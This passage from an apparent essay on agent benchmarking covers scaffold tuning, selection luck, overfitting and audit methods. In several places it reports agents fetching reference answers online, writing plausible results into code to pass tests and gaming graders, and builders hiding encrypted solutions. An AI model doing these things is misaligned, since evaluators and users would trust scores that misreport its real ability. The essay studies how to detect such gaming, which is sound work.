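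METR and AISI also differ on how much elicitation effort to assume. METR aims to estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work. AISI suggests relating elicitation to particular attackers, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A score from a plain scaffold might then represent what an amateur could achieve, and a score from a heavily tuned one what a well-funded group could. Separate scores are more informative than a single maximum, but they require several scaffolds and a believable account of what each attacker could build.

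A tester can easily combine the two, using AISI's steps to plan the experiment and METR's categories to decide what to do with a broken run. Neither document covers how much a builder's score rises just from trying many variants, but this can be calculated.

### How lucky the best variant is

Suppose a builder makes 20 variants of a scaffold that are all equally good, with a true pass rate of 50%, and runs each once on 100 tasks. The standard error of each score, its typical distance from the true rate, is

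√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or five points. The highest of 20 independent scores will on average lie about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. The winner should therefore score about 59%, and nine of those points are luck. On 500 tasks the standard error is 2.2 points and the winner looks about four points too good.

The scores of real variants are not independent, because the variants share a model and a set of tasks. If the set happens to be easy, all the scores rise together. With a correlation r between the variants' errors, the expected excess of the best score is

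excess = c(k) · √(p(1 − p)/n) · √(1 − r)

where k is the number of variants, n the number of tasks, p the true pass rate, and c(k) the average height of the best of k draws from a standard bell curve. The last factor appears because each error has two parts. The part that all variants share makes up a fraction r of the variance and can't affect which variant wins. Only the remaining fraction, 1 − r, gives the builder something to select.

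Ben Sghaier and colleagues' tests of Qwen Code allow a rough estimate of r. The agreement they found between two runs of the same release corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, which should be reasonable for variants that differ only slightly. Variants that take quite different approaches to the tasks would have a lower correlation. With p at 50%, the best variant looks too good by this many points:

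| Variants tried | 100 tasks, independent | 100 tasks, r = 0.7 | 500 tasks, independent | 500 tasks, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 3.1 |

Even when the variants are strongly correlated, the best of 20 variants on 100 tasks looks five points better than it is, which is more than the three points that SWE-agent's linter added. The number of tasks matters more than the number of variants. Going from 20 to 100 independent variants adds about three points to the overestimate, while going from 100 to 500 tasks removes more than half of it.

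Builders can still reasonably choose the variant with the highest score. If the variants are equally good, the choice does no harm, and if one is clearly better, it will probably win without much luck and its score will be less inflated. But publishing the winning score is a mistake. A reader who knows how many variants the builder tried can at least estimate the excess, so the record should include the variants the builder rejected.

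### Luck in the run and fit to the tasks

Rerunning the winning scaffold on the same tasks is an easy check that removes some of the excess from its score. An agent that solves a task half the time may have succeeded in the winning run, but its chance of succeeding in the next run is still one half.

Other gains persist no matter how often the builder reruns the tasks. If he adds a hint that helps with three of his development tasks, it will help with those three every time, and he can only find out whether it helps with anything else by testing it on new tasks.

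Suppose the original scaffold solves 50% of the development tasks and 50% of the held-out tasks. The chosen variant scores 62% on the development tasks in the run used to select it, averages 57% over ten further runs on the same tasks, and scores 52% on the held-out tasks. The drop from 62% to 57% is due to luck in the selection run, and the drop from 57% to 52% is due to fitting the development tasks. Two points of the apparent 12-point gain remain, and with a few hundred held-out tasks even those could be noise.

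Fit can grow much larger than the table above suggests when a builder combines many small changes. Suppose there are 20 possible edits to a prompt, and each helps on some tasks and hurts equally on others, so it doesn't change the average score over all tasks of that kind. On a particular set of 100 development tasks, each edit will still gain or lose a few tasks by chance, say with a standard deviation of two. The best single edit would gain about 3.7 tasks. But if the builder tests the edits one at a time, with enough reruns to measure each effect, and keeps every edit that helps, he will keep about ten, with an average gain of 1.6 tasks each. If their effects add up, his score rises by 16 points. The gain persists on every rerun of the development tasks but disappears entirely on new tasks.

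A person would rarely have the patience for so many reruns. They are much easier for automatic scaffold optimisers, which are programs that rewrite a scaffold and test each version.

### Using the same test set again and again

A scaffold can also be fitted to held-out tasks. A builder who sees a disappointing held-out score, changes the scaffold and tries again has used those tasks for development, even if he never read one of them. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that the usual margin of error then no longer applies, because its formula assumes that the system is independent of the test data, which is no longer true once earlier scores have influenced the system. On public leaderboards, researchers across a whole field repeat this process.

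In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse a test set safely. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that the analyst accesses the held-out data only through a differentially private algorithm. The algorithm's answers hardly depend on any single item in the data, usually because it adds random noise. Each answer therefore reveals very little that is specific to the test set, and this guarantee holds even when the analyst bases new questions on earlier answers.

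*The ladder mechanism for ml competitions* describes a simpler method, designed by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt. Their leaderboard, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. A participant with the 20 worthless edits would learn nothing from most of his attempts, because each edit alone changes the score too little.

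Both methods work best with large test sets. In a set of 40 tasks, each task is worth 2.5 points, and the noise needed to hide one task's influence would also hide most real improvements. With 100 tasks, a Ladder with a threshold of one standard error would filter out gains below about five points. Both methods also assume that the builder sees only scores. A builder who reads the record of a failed run learns far more about the task than he would from the score.

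For a small agent benchmark, the practical approach is to look at the held-out tasks rarely. A builder who expects to need several final tests can split the held-out tasks into sealed batches beforehand and use a new batch for each test. Each score is less precise because it comes from fewer tasks, but its margin of error is valid.

### Why the damage was often small, and may not be here

Researchers who looked for harm from reused test sets often found less than theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined over 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Participants could check their progress on one test set as they worked, while a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Comparing the rankings from the two sets gave little evidence of substantial overfitting.

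van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, broke the rule deliberately. He tuned the settings of models on the test sets of the image benchmark CIFAR-10, of MNIST-1D, which consists of one-dimensional signals, and of three language tasks, and compared the outcome with proper tuning on separate data. The scores did rise, but often by less than other sources of noise, and in many cases both methods chose the same model. The ranking of the models stayed essentially the same.

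In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt writes that machine-learning researchers put test sets on the internet despite statisticians' advice to lock them in a vault. Yet the image benchmark ImageNet guided real progress for nearly a decade. His explanation is that a model that beats another on ImageNet will usually beat it on other datasets too, even though both models' accuracies will change.

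The size of CIFAR-10's standard test set, 10,000 images, probably helped too. If models classify 95% of them correctly, the best of 20 independent variants would score only 0.4 points too high by the formula above, and correlation between variants would reduce this further.

Hardt doesn't expect the past good fortune to continue automatically. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) summarized his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but not unfixable. One reason he gives in his essay is that language models train on much of the internet, so nobody knows how well each has prepared for a given test. A worse model may score higher because it has seen more similar material. He suggests giving every model the same task-specific training before the test so that all are equally prepared.

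Scaffolds create a similar problem, since one model's scaffold may have had months of tuning on the benchmark while another's took an afternoon to write. Van Gemert's reassuring result about rankings assumes that everyone tunes in the same way. A stable ranking would also not be enough for the many readers of agent benchmarks who want the pass rate itself, for example to decide whether a model is dangerous or worth its price.

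Agent benchmarks are also small, and a scaffold can contain written advice about individual tasks, so it is easy to fit to the benchmark. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tested this on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. An automatic optimiser revised the scaffold using 45 tasks, and the researchers chose the best version using ten more. In the final test on the remaining 34, that version raised the score by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, made no difference with GPT-5.4 and lowered the score by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini.

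The researchers conclude that such methods tend to overfit severely. Their results do not show a general gain, but each of the 34 tasks is worth 2.9 points, so the test could have missed a real improvement of a few points. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) found the opposite pattern in some tuned scaffolds for coding, which became less reliable on 19 validation tasks and more reliable on the test tasks. With sets this small, a builder who follows every step correctly may still be unable to tell a modest improvement from none.

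## When a tuned scaffold counts as overfitted

Even a builder with plenty of held-out tasks has to decide what kind of new task the gain should carry over to. Suppose a linter raises an agent's pass rate by six points on a benchmark of Python bugs, by five points on new Python bugs, and not at all on logic puzzles. Most of the benchmark gain supports a claim that the agent fixes Python bugs. None of it supports a claim that the model inside the agent reasons better, because that claim also covers puzzles, proofs and other reasoning tasks.

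A scaffold is therefore overfitted only relative to a claim. Let G(X) be the gain that the tuned scaffold h brings on tasks of kind X, compared with the scaffold h₀ that the builder started from:

G(X) = S(m, h, X, b) − S(m, h₀, X, b)

If T is the set of measured tasks and C is everything the claim covers, then

overfitting = G(T) − G(C)

In the example, this is one point for the claim about Python bugs and six points for the claim about reasoning. The claim therefore has to be stated before anyone can judge whether the linter is overfitted.

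### How general the claim is

*AI Agents That Matter* distinguishes four levels of generality and says which held-out tasks each level needs. The last column of this table gives its count of the benchmarks that had suitable ones:

| Level | What the agent should handle | Example | What to hold out | Benchmarks with suitable held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One kind of job under fixed conditions | US grade-school maths problems | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
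| Task-specific | One kind of job under changing conditions | Booking flights, even after the website changes its layout | Examples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Any job in one field | Anything people do on the web | New kinds of job | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose | Jobs in many fields | Both web browsing and robotics | New fields | 0 of 2 |

The principle behind the table is that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out tasks should differ from those its builder could study. Testing a flight-booking agent on new bookings at the same website shows whether it has memorised particular bookings, but not whether it would still work after a redesign of the site.

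A 2024 survey of 17 agent benchmarks found that ten had held-out tasks, and that five of those ten sets suited the benchmark's level of generality. The other seven had none, and the survey found no plans to create any, although the developers of two intended to add new tasks. The researchers classed SWE-bench as task-specific because it tests only whether agents can resolve GitHub issues, and they found its held-out projects too similar to the training projects. They suggested adding projects in languages other than Python. The developers of WebShop, an online shopping benchmark, did better by also testing their agent on real websites such as Amazon.

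These numbers are rough. The researchers often had to guess the level because a benchmark's developers hadn't stated one, and several of the benchmarks have changed since 2024. The researchers also accepted held-out tasks that anyone can download, such as those in SWE-bench. These tasks offer little protection against someone who tunes a scaffold by hand.

It also seems better to assign a level to each claim than to each benchmark. People use the same SWE-bench score to support claims about 12 particular projects, about Python software and about programming in general. New issues from the same projects would be enough to test the narrowest claim. The claim about Python software needs to be tested on unfamiliar Python projects, and the claim about programming on other languages.

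### An agent fitted to its websites

STeP, the agent with a built-in rule for finding user profiles on WebArena's copy of Reddit, shows that a design can pass at one level and fail at another. It solved 35.8% of tasks, more than double the rate of the best agent in WebArena's original paper and more than ten points ahead of the next-best agent.

STeP's rules were perfectly good for a claim about WebArena's sites as they stood. Claiming that an agent could do the same jobs over several years would require testing how well the rules work after the sites change, which WebArena doesn't do. Even reliable rules can fail often in combination, because an agent may need dozens of them for one task. If each of 30 steps independently has a 1% chance of failing because a page has changed, at least one step will fail in 26% of tasks (1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26).

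To support a claim about the web in general, STeP would have to be tested on websites its developers had never seen. *AI Agents That Matter* predicts that STeP's pass rate would be drastically lower on such sites, because none of its hand-written rules would apply, but does not test this prediction.

STeP's score also had problems unrelated to overfitting. Its developers left out eight tasks. The forum's limit on how often a user can post interfered with 30 of the 129 forum tasks, and the evaluation counted at least one blocked post as a success. Readers therefore can't attribute all of STeP's lead to its site-specific rules.

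### Fit to the tasks and fit to the domain

ARC Prize distinguishes two kinds of overfitting in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes its benchmark of small video games on a grid. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize has published 25 games as a demonstration and keeps another 110 private.

Task-specific overfitting occurs when a developer builds an agent with knowledge of the public games and then scores it on those same games. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a scaffold that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on every public game. Domain-specific overfitting occurs when a developer builds an agent for this type of game, for example by training a model on thousands of computer-generated lookalikes or writing strategies for such games into the scaffold. The agent could then do well on games of this type that it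 has never seen without being better at anything else.

The word "task" means different things in the two papers. ARC Prize's definition uses it for a single game, while the task-specific level in the table above covers a whole kind of job, such as booking flights.

The two kinds of overfitting add up. Let D stand for all the tasks of the type from which the benchmark's makers drew T. Then

G(T) − G(C) = [G(T) − G(D)] + [G(D) − G(C)]

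where the first bracket is task-specific overfitting and the second is domain-specific. Suppose a scaffold adds 12 points on the games its builder studied, 7 on new games of the same type, and 1 on unfamiliar problems of other types. For a claim about unfamiliar problems in general, 11 of the 12 points are overfitting, five of them task-specific and six domain-specific. For a claim about this type of game alone, C is the same as D, so only the five points count.

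### Six questions about a tuned scaffold

Somebody who reads a published score usually knows G(T) at best, and has to judge from other evidence how far G(C) might fall below it. These questions help:

1. What had the builder seen?
2. Does the tool contain answers, a strategy or only an interface?
3. Does the gain reach unseen tasks at the level of the claim?
4. Would real users have the tool?
5. Did the compared models get equal treatment?
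6. Does the claim name the scaffold?

A builder who saw neither the test tasks nor any scores on them can't have fitted the scaffold to those tasks, though he may still have fitted it to their domain. If he did see the tasks, that is only grounds for suspicion, since he may have learned something from them that helps on other tasks too. ARC Prize is stricter and keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard, because it can't make sure that designers haven't used those games. This makes sense for an organiser who can't watch every entrant, but it also excludes some scaffolds that aren't overfitted.

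Stored answers are decisive evidence of overfitting, because they are useless on any other task. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that the makers of an agent called OB-1 had hidden encrypted solutions in its program. The organisers removed OB-1, and its makers apologised publicly. Answers can also enter a scaffold during a run. ForgeCode's agent begins each job by writing a file of notes, which is a general step, but in several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and copied it into the notes. Terminal-Bench changed those results to zero. A reviewer therefore has to check what a scaffold contained during the run as well as what its maker put in.

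Strategies are harder to judge, because some work on many tasks and others on only one. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, compared automatic optimisers that tuned the same GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard Terminal-Bench tasks. They then ran each result on those 12 tasks and ten new ones. The optimiser GEPA, which could change only the prompt, expanded it from 5 lines to 103, mostly lessons labelled by task. Another, Meta Harness, changed the scaffold's code so that it recognised more reliably when a command had finished and coped better with malformed tool calls. The figures for the new tasks in this table follow from the published pass rates:

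| Scaffold | 12 tasks used for tuning | 10 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% | 50% |
| With GEPA's lessons on individual tasks | 70.8% | 35% |
| With Meta Harness's general repairs | 66.6% | 70% |

The lessons raised the score on the tuning tasks more than the general repairs did, but lowered it from 50% to 35% on the new tasks. This fits the definition of overfitting, but the evidence is thin. Each agent attempted each new task only twice, so the drop amounts to three runs out of 20. In addition, Wang and colleagues work for RELAI.ai, whose optimiser had the best overall result in the comparison and reached 65% on the new tasks.

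A tool that provides only an interface, such as a file viewer, gives the least reason to suspect overfitting, although it may still suit one model better than another.

The question about unseen tasks is the most direct of the six, because answering it gives an estimate of G(C) itself. The answer is decisive if there are enough new tasks and they match the level of the claim. Some loss of gain on new tasks is normal. *Harness-Delta Attribution* tested optimised scaffolds in 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and used validation tasks to choose among the candidates. In 14 of the 16, the held-out gain was still smaller than the best gain on the search tasks. A builder whose gain falls from 12 points to 7 on new tasks hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, as long as he claims only a 7-point gain.

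Whether a tuned scaffold counts as overfitted can also depend on how many attempts the agent gets. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes a scaffold that an optimiser had tuned for sorting texts into categories. When the researchers tested it on datasets unlike those used for tuning, its success rate on a single attempt rose slightly on two of them. But when they counted the problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, the tuned scaffold did worse than the original on all of the datasets tested, including those two. An evaluator who wants to know the most the model can do should therefore prefer the original scaffold, even though the tuned one is slightly better for users who need a single answer on those two datasets.

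Whether users have the tool decides whether a claim about a product is valid, however general the tool is, but it matters much less for a claim about a model. A tool that users have can still be narrow, as when a customer's agent comes with instructions for one website that are useless on another.

Unequal treatment invalidates a claim that one model or agent is better than another. The conditions that must be equal depend on the comparison. Terminal-Bench lets entrants choose their scaffold, but according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), its official rules require five runs per task and forbid changes to time limits, processing power, memory or storage. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains that a leaderboard is useful only to the extent that it evaluates all entries equally. OB-1 had also broken the rule on time limits, although its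 makers resubmitted with the correct limits and regained first place. These rules are suitable for ranking complete agents, but they don't isolate the model's contribution.

To compare models, a tester would also have to hold the scaffold constant, and even this may be unfair if the builder tuned it with only one of them. In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026), an optimised scaffold kept notes and sent all of them back to the model on every turn, with no limit on length. This worked with the terse model used for tuning. When the researchers substituted a wordier model from another company, the scaffold returned nothing on 99 of 372 tasks at the highest effort setting and on 65 at the lowest. Other scaffolds transfer better. *HarnessCompass* tuned one with GPT-5.4 and then ran it unchanged with Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose pass rate on the held-out tasks rose from 70.2% with a plain command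 line to 73.6%.

Testing two models in the same scaffold doesn't rule out overfitting, because an overfitted scaffold can raise both models' scores far above what they would get on new tasks.

Finally, if a claim doesn't name the scaffold, readers may credit the model with everything the scaffold contributed. The omission is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't show that the gain is false. A claim that names the scaffold can still be too broad. The reported result supports "STeP solves 35.8% of WebArena's tasks" but not "STeP solves 35.8% of tasks on the web."

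### Six tools

The table applies these questions to six common tools. It has no column for equal treatment, because giving any of these tools to only one model would distort a comparison.

| Tool | What the builder had seen | What it contains | Where the gain should carry over | Do users have it? | A claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf linter | Nothing from the benchmark | A general check on code | Most code in the same language | Yes, if the product includes it | "This agent, with a linter, fixes Python bugs" |
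| Linter with rules written after reading failed test tasks | The test tasks | Knowledge of particular mistakes | Unknown without new tasks | Only if the maker ships the rules | None beyond the test tasks, until the builder tries new ones |
| The project's own test suite | Nothing, since the tests come with the project | Part of what the developers want the code to do | Projects with similar tests | Yes, where a project has tests | "This agent fixes bugs in well-tested projects" |
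| Access to the grader's tests | The grading material | The answers, or strong clues to them | Only jobs where the user supplies the final tests | Usually not | "This agent can write code that passes given tests" |
| Site-specific instructions | The websites in the test | A strategy for those sites | New jobs on the same sites, until they change | Yes, if they use those sites | "This agent, with our instructions, works on these sites" |
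| General retry loop | Nothing from the benchmark | More attempts | Any job where something can check the result | Yes, if they pay for the attempts | "This agent solves this share of tasks in up to five attempts" |

The linter with custom rules is the hardest to judge. A rule against undefined variables could raise the test score by as much as a rule about a function that Django's developers have renamed, but the second rule would help only with Django. Reading the rules helps the builder predict which will be useful elsewhere, but the builder has to run the scaffold on new tasks to measure how much they help.

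The project's test suite and the grader's tests both run the code and report what fails, but users normally have only the project's suite. Terminal-Bench removed an agent called Pilot because its makers had uploaded the folder containing each task's tests along with the agent. They said this was an accident from reusing their own testing code, and the organisers invited them to resubmit. Their intentions matter for deciding whether they cheated, but the score was invalid either way.

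Site-specific instructions can be good engineering. A bank that wants an agent for its own website should tell the agent how that website works. It should also test the agent again after each redesign, and it shouldn't advertise the results as a measure of how well the agent uses the web in general.

A retry loop contains no knowledge of any task, so overfitting is rarely the problem. But retries can make other parts of a scaffold look more useful than they are. *AI Agents That Matter* tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that come with example tests. The researchers compared elaborate agents, which debug their code or reflect on their errors, with a simple loop. If an answer failed the example tests, the loop asked the model again, up to five times in all, with gradually more randomness. These are the results for a version of GPT-4 from June 2023:

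| Agent | Pass rate | Cost of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 86.5% | $2.94 |
| Simple loop with increasing randomness | 90.6% | $3.88 |
| LDB, which debugs its code | 91.2% | $9.31 |
| LATS, which searches through alternative solutions | 83.5% | $360.02 |

The simple loop did about as well as LDB for less than half the cost. Retries alone produced most of LDB's gain over a single attempt, so that gain doesn't show that debugging helped. The problems are short and the model is old, and the researchers note that elaborate methods may be more useful on harder tasks such as SWE-bench. But anyone who claims a gain from a complicated scaffold should first compare it with plain retries at a similar cost.

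### Why a hidden test set is not enough

One could argue that these questions are unnecessary if a benchmark's organisers keep the test tasks secret. Overfitting a scaffold to the public tasks would then only hurt the builder's final score, so he could use any linter, prompt or workflow he likes. On this view, organisers should focus on protecting the hidden tasks, and rules about scaffolds are pointless.

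Testing on hidden games is a strong alternative to rules against task-specific overfitting. A scaffold that replays the public games will fail on hidden ones, so nobody needs to inspect its code. A hidden set is also fairer than a ban to builders who have seen the public tasks, because they keep the benefit of anything general they learned from them.

But hidden tasks from the same source as the public ones only measure G(D). They can reveal task-specific overfitting, which is the gap between G(T) and G(D), but not the gap between G(D) and G(C). For example, a scaffold with strategies for one type of game does well on hidden games of that type. The scaffolds that stronger models wrote for GPT-5.4-mini have the same problem. Their rules worked on thousands of unseen questions, but those questions came from the same four benchmarks.

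ARC Prize believes that something similar happened to its earlier benchmarks, whose official scores already came from private tasks. Those tasks are coloured grids, which a model receives as numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could get round the private set without ever seeing it:

1. Have a model generate new tasks that resemble the public ones.
2. Have the model solve them, and keep the solutions that pass an automatic check.
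3. Train the model on the successful reasoning, then repeat the process with more tasks.

Few private test tasks would be truly new to a model trained on millions of generated ones. As evidence, ARC Prize quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which assigned the benchmark's usual colours to the numbers although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour code. This strongly suggests that the model's training data included ARC material. It doesn't show how much that material raised the score, or whether Google targeted the benchmark. The example concerns training rather than scaffolds, but a builder could use the same generated tasks to tune a scaffold.

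Hidden sets should, in principle, contain more varied tasks, because tasks drawn from everything the claim covers would measure G(C) directly. ARC Prize has moved in this direction by deliberately making its private games different from the public ones. It also checks that the games differ from each other. Two games are probably too alike if one program can solve both and is less than half as long as their separate solutions combined.

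Broader claims are harder to test, though. Hidden issues from unfamiliar Python projects are fairly easy to collect, but testing a claim about general intelligence would require hidden tasks from fields that no builder had prepared for. Even the private ARC-AGI-3 games share a grid, a small set of actions and a division into levels, so someone could still write a scaffold for this type of game. That is why ARC Prize both uses private games and bars custom scaffolds from its official leaderboard.

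A hidden test set also cannot show how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Ranking models still requires a rule about what the scaffolds may contain, or at least further runs with every model in the same scaffold.

Organisers who have a hidden test set and rank complete agents on one type of job can therefore let builders do as they please. If they also use the scores to compare models or make wider claims, they need additional rules.

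### What strict rules would exclude

Rules against tuned scaffolds can also exclude improvements that would help almost everyone. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) started with a 49-line scaffold that had a short prompt, a command line and a basic loop. In each of five rounds, a model attempted 60 tasks from five benchmarks, read the records and rewrote the scaffold it was running in. Other tasks from these benchmarks stayed hidden until the end.

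All four models in the experiment soon added limits on the length of command output, time limits for commands and a way to shorten old messages. Three also added a check that the agent had delivered its work before it stopped. On the held-out tasks, the average score rose by 5.3 points for GLM-5.3 and by 5.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Xu then tried GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold on five benchmarks not used in the tuning. The average rose from 58.5 to 70.9, nearly the same as with OpenAI's Codex (71.2).

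About nine-tenths of this last gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent searches a large collection of documents. The pass rate there rose from 34% to 90%. With the original scaffold, a broad search could return tens of millions of characters, which exceeded the model's input limit and ended the run. This happened on 65 tasks. The new scaffold cut off long outputs, which let the agent answer 57 of those tasks correctly.

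If testers had been forbidden to change the scaffold after reading failed benchmark tasks, the score would have stayed at 34%. That score is a poor measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, since most of the failures came from output that no model could have read. The repair also worked on a benchmark that wasn't used in the tuning. A tester who wants to compare models under common conditions should therefore include repairs like this in the minimal scaffold and give them to every model.

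This kind of engineering helps only as often as the problem it fixes occurs. In the same experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol gained an average of only 1.6 points on the other four unfamiliar benchmarks, which could be chance.

A change to a scaffold can look general and still do harm, so looking general is not enough reason to accept it. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, also added a rule for deleting old messages, but its version could delete the user's requests. The agent then inspected its surroundings repeatedly until time ran out, and its average score ended 9.2 points below that of the original scaffold. In a later stage, GPT-5.6 Sol tuned its scaffold for a sixth benchmark and added a rule that made one category of tasks in an earlier benchmark impossible. The pass rate on that earlier benchmark fell from 47% to 38%.

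Another possibility is to limit how much code each round of tuning can add. Xu allowed 500 new lines in the first round and only 100 in the fifth, because in early trials without a limit the scaffold had collected patterns that held only for individual tasks. This is promising because a limit leaves less room for special cases. But Xu didn't run a controlled comparison with and without the limit, so its effect is unknown. The 103-line prompt from GEPA would also have fitted easily within the first-round limit.

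ARC Prize accepts that research on scaffolds is useful even when it doesn't measure progress towards general intelligence. It expects the most general ideas to end up inside the models or behind the interfaces that companies sell. Its example is chain-of-thought reasoning, which began as a way of prompting models to write out their steps and which OpenAI later built into its o1 model. Strict rules can therefore exclude an idea while it is part of an outside scaffold and allow it once a developer has built it into a model or its interface. ARC Prize also acknowledges that a model may already use tools behind its interface, where outside testers can't see them, so a ban on custom scaffolds restricts outsiders more than it restricts the model's developer.

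As a compromise, ARC Prize runs a separate community leaderboard for custom scaffolds. Anyone can submit a result, but ARC Prize doesn't verify the scores by default, and it warns readers not to take them as evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

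## Testing whether a scaffold's gain carries over

Suppose a tuned scaffold gains 12 points on 200 public tasks, and its builder wants to know how much it would gain on other tasks. He can use these checks, listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Search the scaffold for task content | Copied answers, examples or task names | Encrypted answers, or answers the agent fetches during a run |
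| Read the run logs | Shortcuts, leaked answers and broken tools | How much each of these changed the score |
| Remove one component at a time | Which component produces the gain | Whether that component helps on other tasks |
| Rerun with new seeds | How much of the gain was luck | Fit to the tasks |
| Run fresh tasks of the same kind | Fit to individual tasks | Fit to this kind of task |
| Run another benchmark in the domain | Fit to one benchmark | Why the gain shrank, if it did |
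| Swap the model | Fit to one model | Fit to the tasks |

Searching the scaffold and reading existing logs require no new runs. The other checks do, and their cost depends on the benchmark. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks, and the average cost of one run ranged from $13 to about $450 across the benchmarks. It makes sense to do the cheap checks first, because they may find a leaked answer that makes the expensive ones pointless.

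### Searching the scaffold for task content

A builder can start with a text search of the prompts, code and data files for terms such as task identifiers, expected outputs, and the names of projects or websites in the benchmark.

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) describes two automatic ways to compare a benchmark's test files with other files. One looks for exact matches after standardising the text. The other cuts both texts into overlapping runs of five tokens and calculates their Jaccard similarity:

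J = (runs found in both texts) / (different runs found in either text)

This can catch a lightly reworded task, but it works best on texts of similar length. If a task contains 200 different runs and a scaffold contains 10,000, including all 200 from the task, J is only 0.02, although the scaffold contains the entire task. For a long scaffold, it is better to calculate the share of the task's runs that also occur in the scaffold, which here is 100%.

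The auditors confirmed a match only after reading the original source, because many matches are just standard commands and error messages that any two texts about the same software will share. They also entered identifiers and distinctive passages from 20 SWE-bench tasks into a web search to see whether the tasks and their solutions were easy to find. This check is worth doing whenever the agent has internet access, because the agent could then look up answers that aren't in the scaffold.

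Even a benchmark's official scaffold can contain test tasks. For tau-bench, Kapoor and colleagues used a scaffold from the benchmark's repository that shows the model worked examples. The examples included tasks from the test set, so the researchers discarded every result from that scaffold. Those runs had cost about $1,000. The researchers discovered the leak by reading logs, but comparing the examples with the test tasks would probably have revealed it before the first run.

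Text searches are much less effective when cheating is concealed. A search would have missed the encrypted solutions in OB-1, an agent that Terminal-Bench removed from its leaderboard. Terminal-Bench automatically checks for forbidden settings but also relies on its users to detect cheating afterwards. Cheating is easier to detect when the code is public. ARC Prize verifies outside submissions only if they are open source, and it reviews their code.

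### Reading the run logs

Logs show what an agent did during its runs, including anything it downloaded. Kapoor and colleagues examined 2,184 logs from four benchmarks using Docent, a tool in which a language model searches logs for behaviour that the user describes. Besides the tau-bench leak, they found several problems:

- In eight cases, agents working on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, found the reference answer online, for example in a copy of the dataset on the website Hugging Face.
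- On two scientific benchmarks, CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.
- In roughly 40% of failed tasks on these three benchmarks, the agent met at least one obstacle in the scaffold or environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file.
- AssistantBench told agents to leave the answer blank if they couldn't find it, while the scaffold told them to return an answer and mark it "false". Some models therefore explained why they had no answer, and the grader treated the explanation as their answer.

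A builder can raise the score by fixing the browser crashes or by removing the contradictory instructions. The first fix should also help with most other web tasks, but the second helps only on AssistantBench.

Automatic log reading also makes mistakes. The researchers checked at least 30 flagged logs for each of three questions and agreed with the tool in 87%, 94% and 100% of cases. They didn't measure how many problems it missed, because that is much harder with such long logs. If the tool finds nothing, a leak is less likely but still possible. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, comes with the same warning. After a review of all 2,912 runs on its leaderboard, eight scores were set to zero, six of them for lookups in a computer-aided design task. No model's rank changed as a result.

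Other testers have adopted automatic log reading. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, built a similar tool and found both leaked solutions and attempts to game the grader in its own evaluations. Terminal-Bench announced that it would require the log of every successful run and have an agent examine it. Submitters would be able to challenge the verdict.

Logs don't reliably show how much a problem affected the score. On SciCode, about 98% of unsuccessful runs contained a failed tool call, but so did all the successful runs. Kapoor and colleagues point out that even when a problem is much more common in failed runs, fixing it might only expose the next error. To measure the problem's effect, the builder has to change the scaffold and rerun the tasks.

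### Removing components and rerunning

Suppose the tuned scaffold adds three things to the original: a limit on the length of command output, advice about the projects in the benchmark, and a reminder to check the work. The builder removes one at a time and reruns the 200 tasks. If the gain falls from 12 points to 3 without the advice, most of it depends on knowledge that won't help with other projects. If the gain falls that far without the output limit instead, it is more likely to carry over, because many kinds of work produce very long outputs. As with the three checks in *EviACT*, the separate effects don't have to add up to the whole gain.

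The same method can measure the effect of leaked answers. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Some of that loss could come from legitimate uses of the site, so evaluators still need the logs to interpret it.

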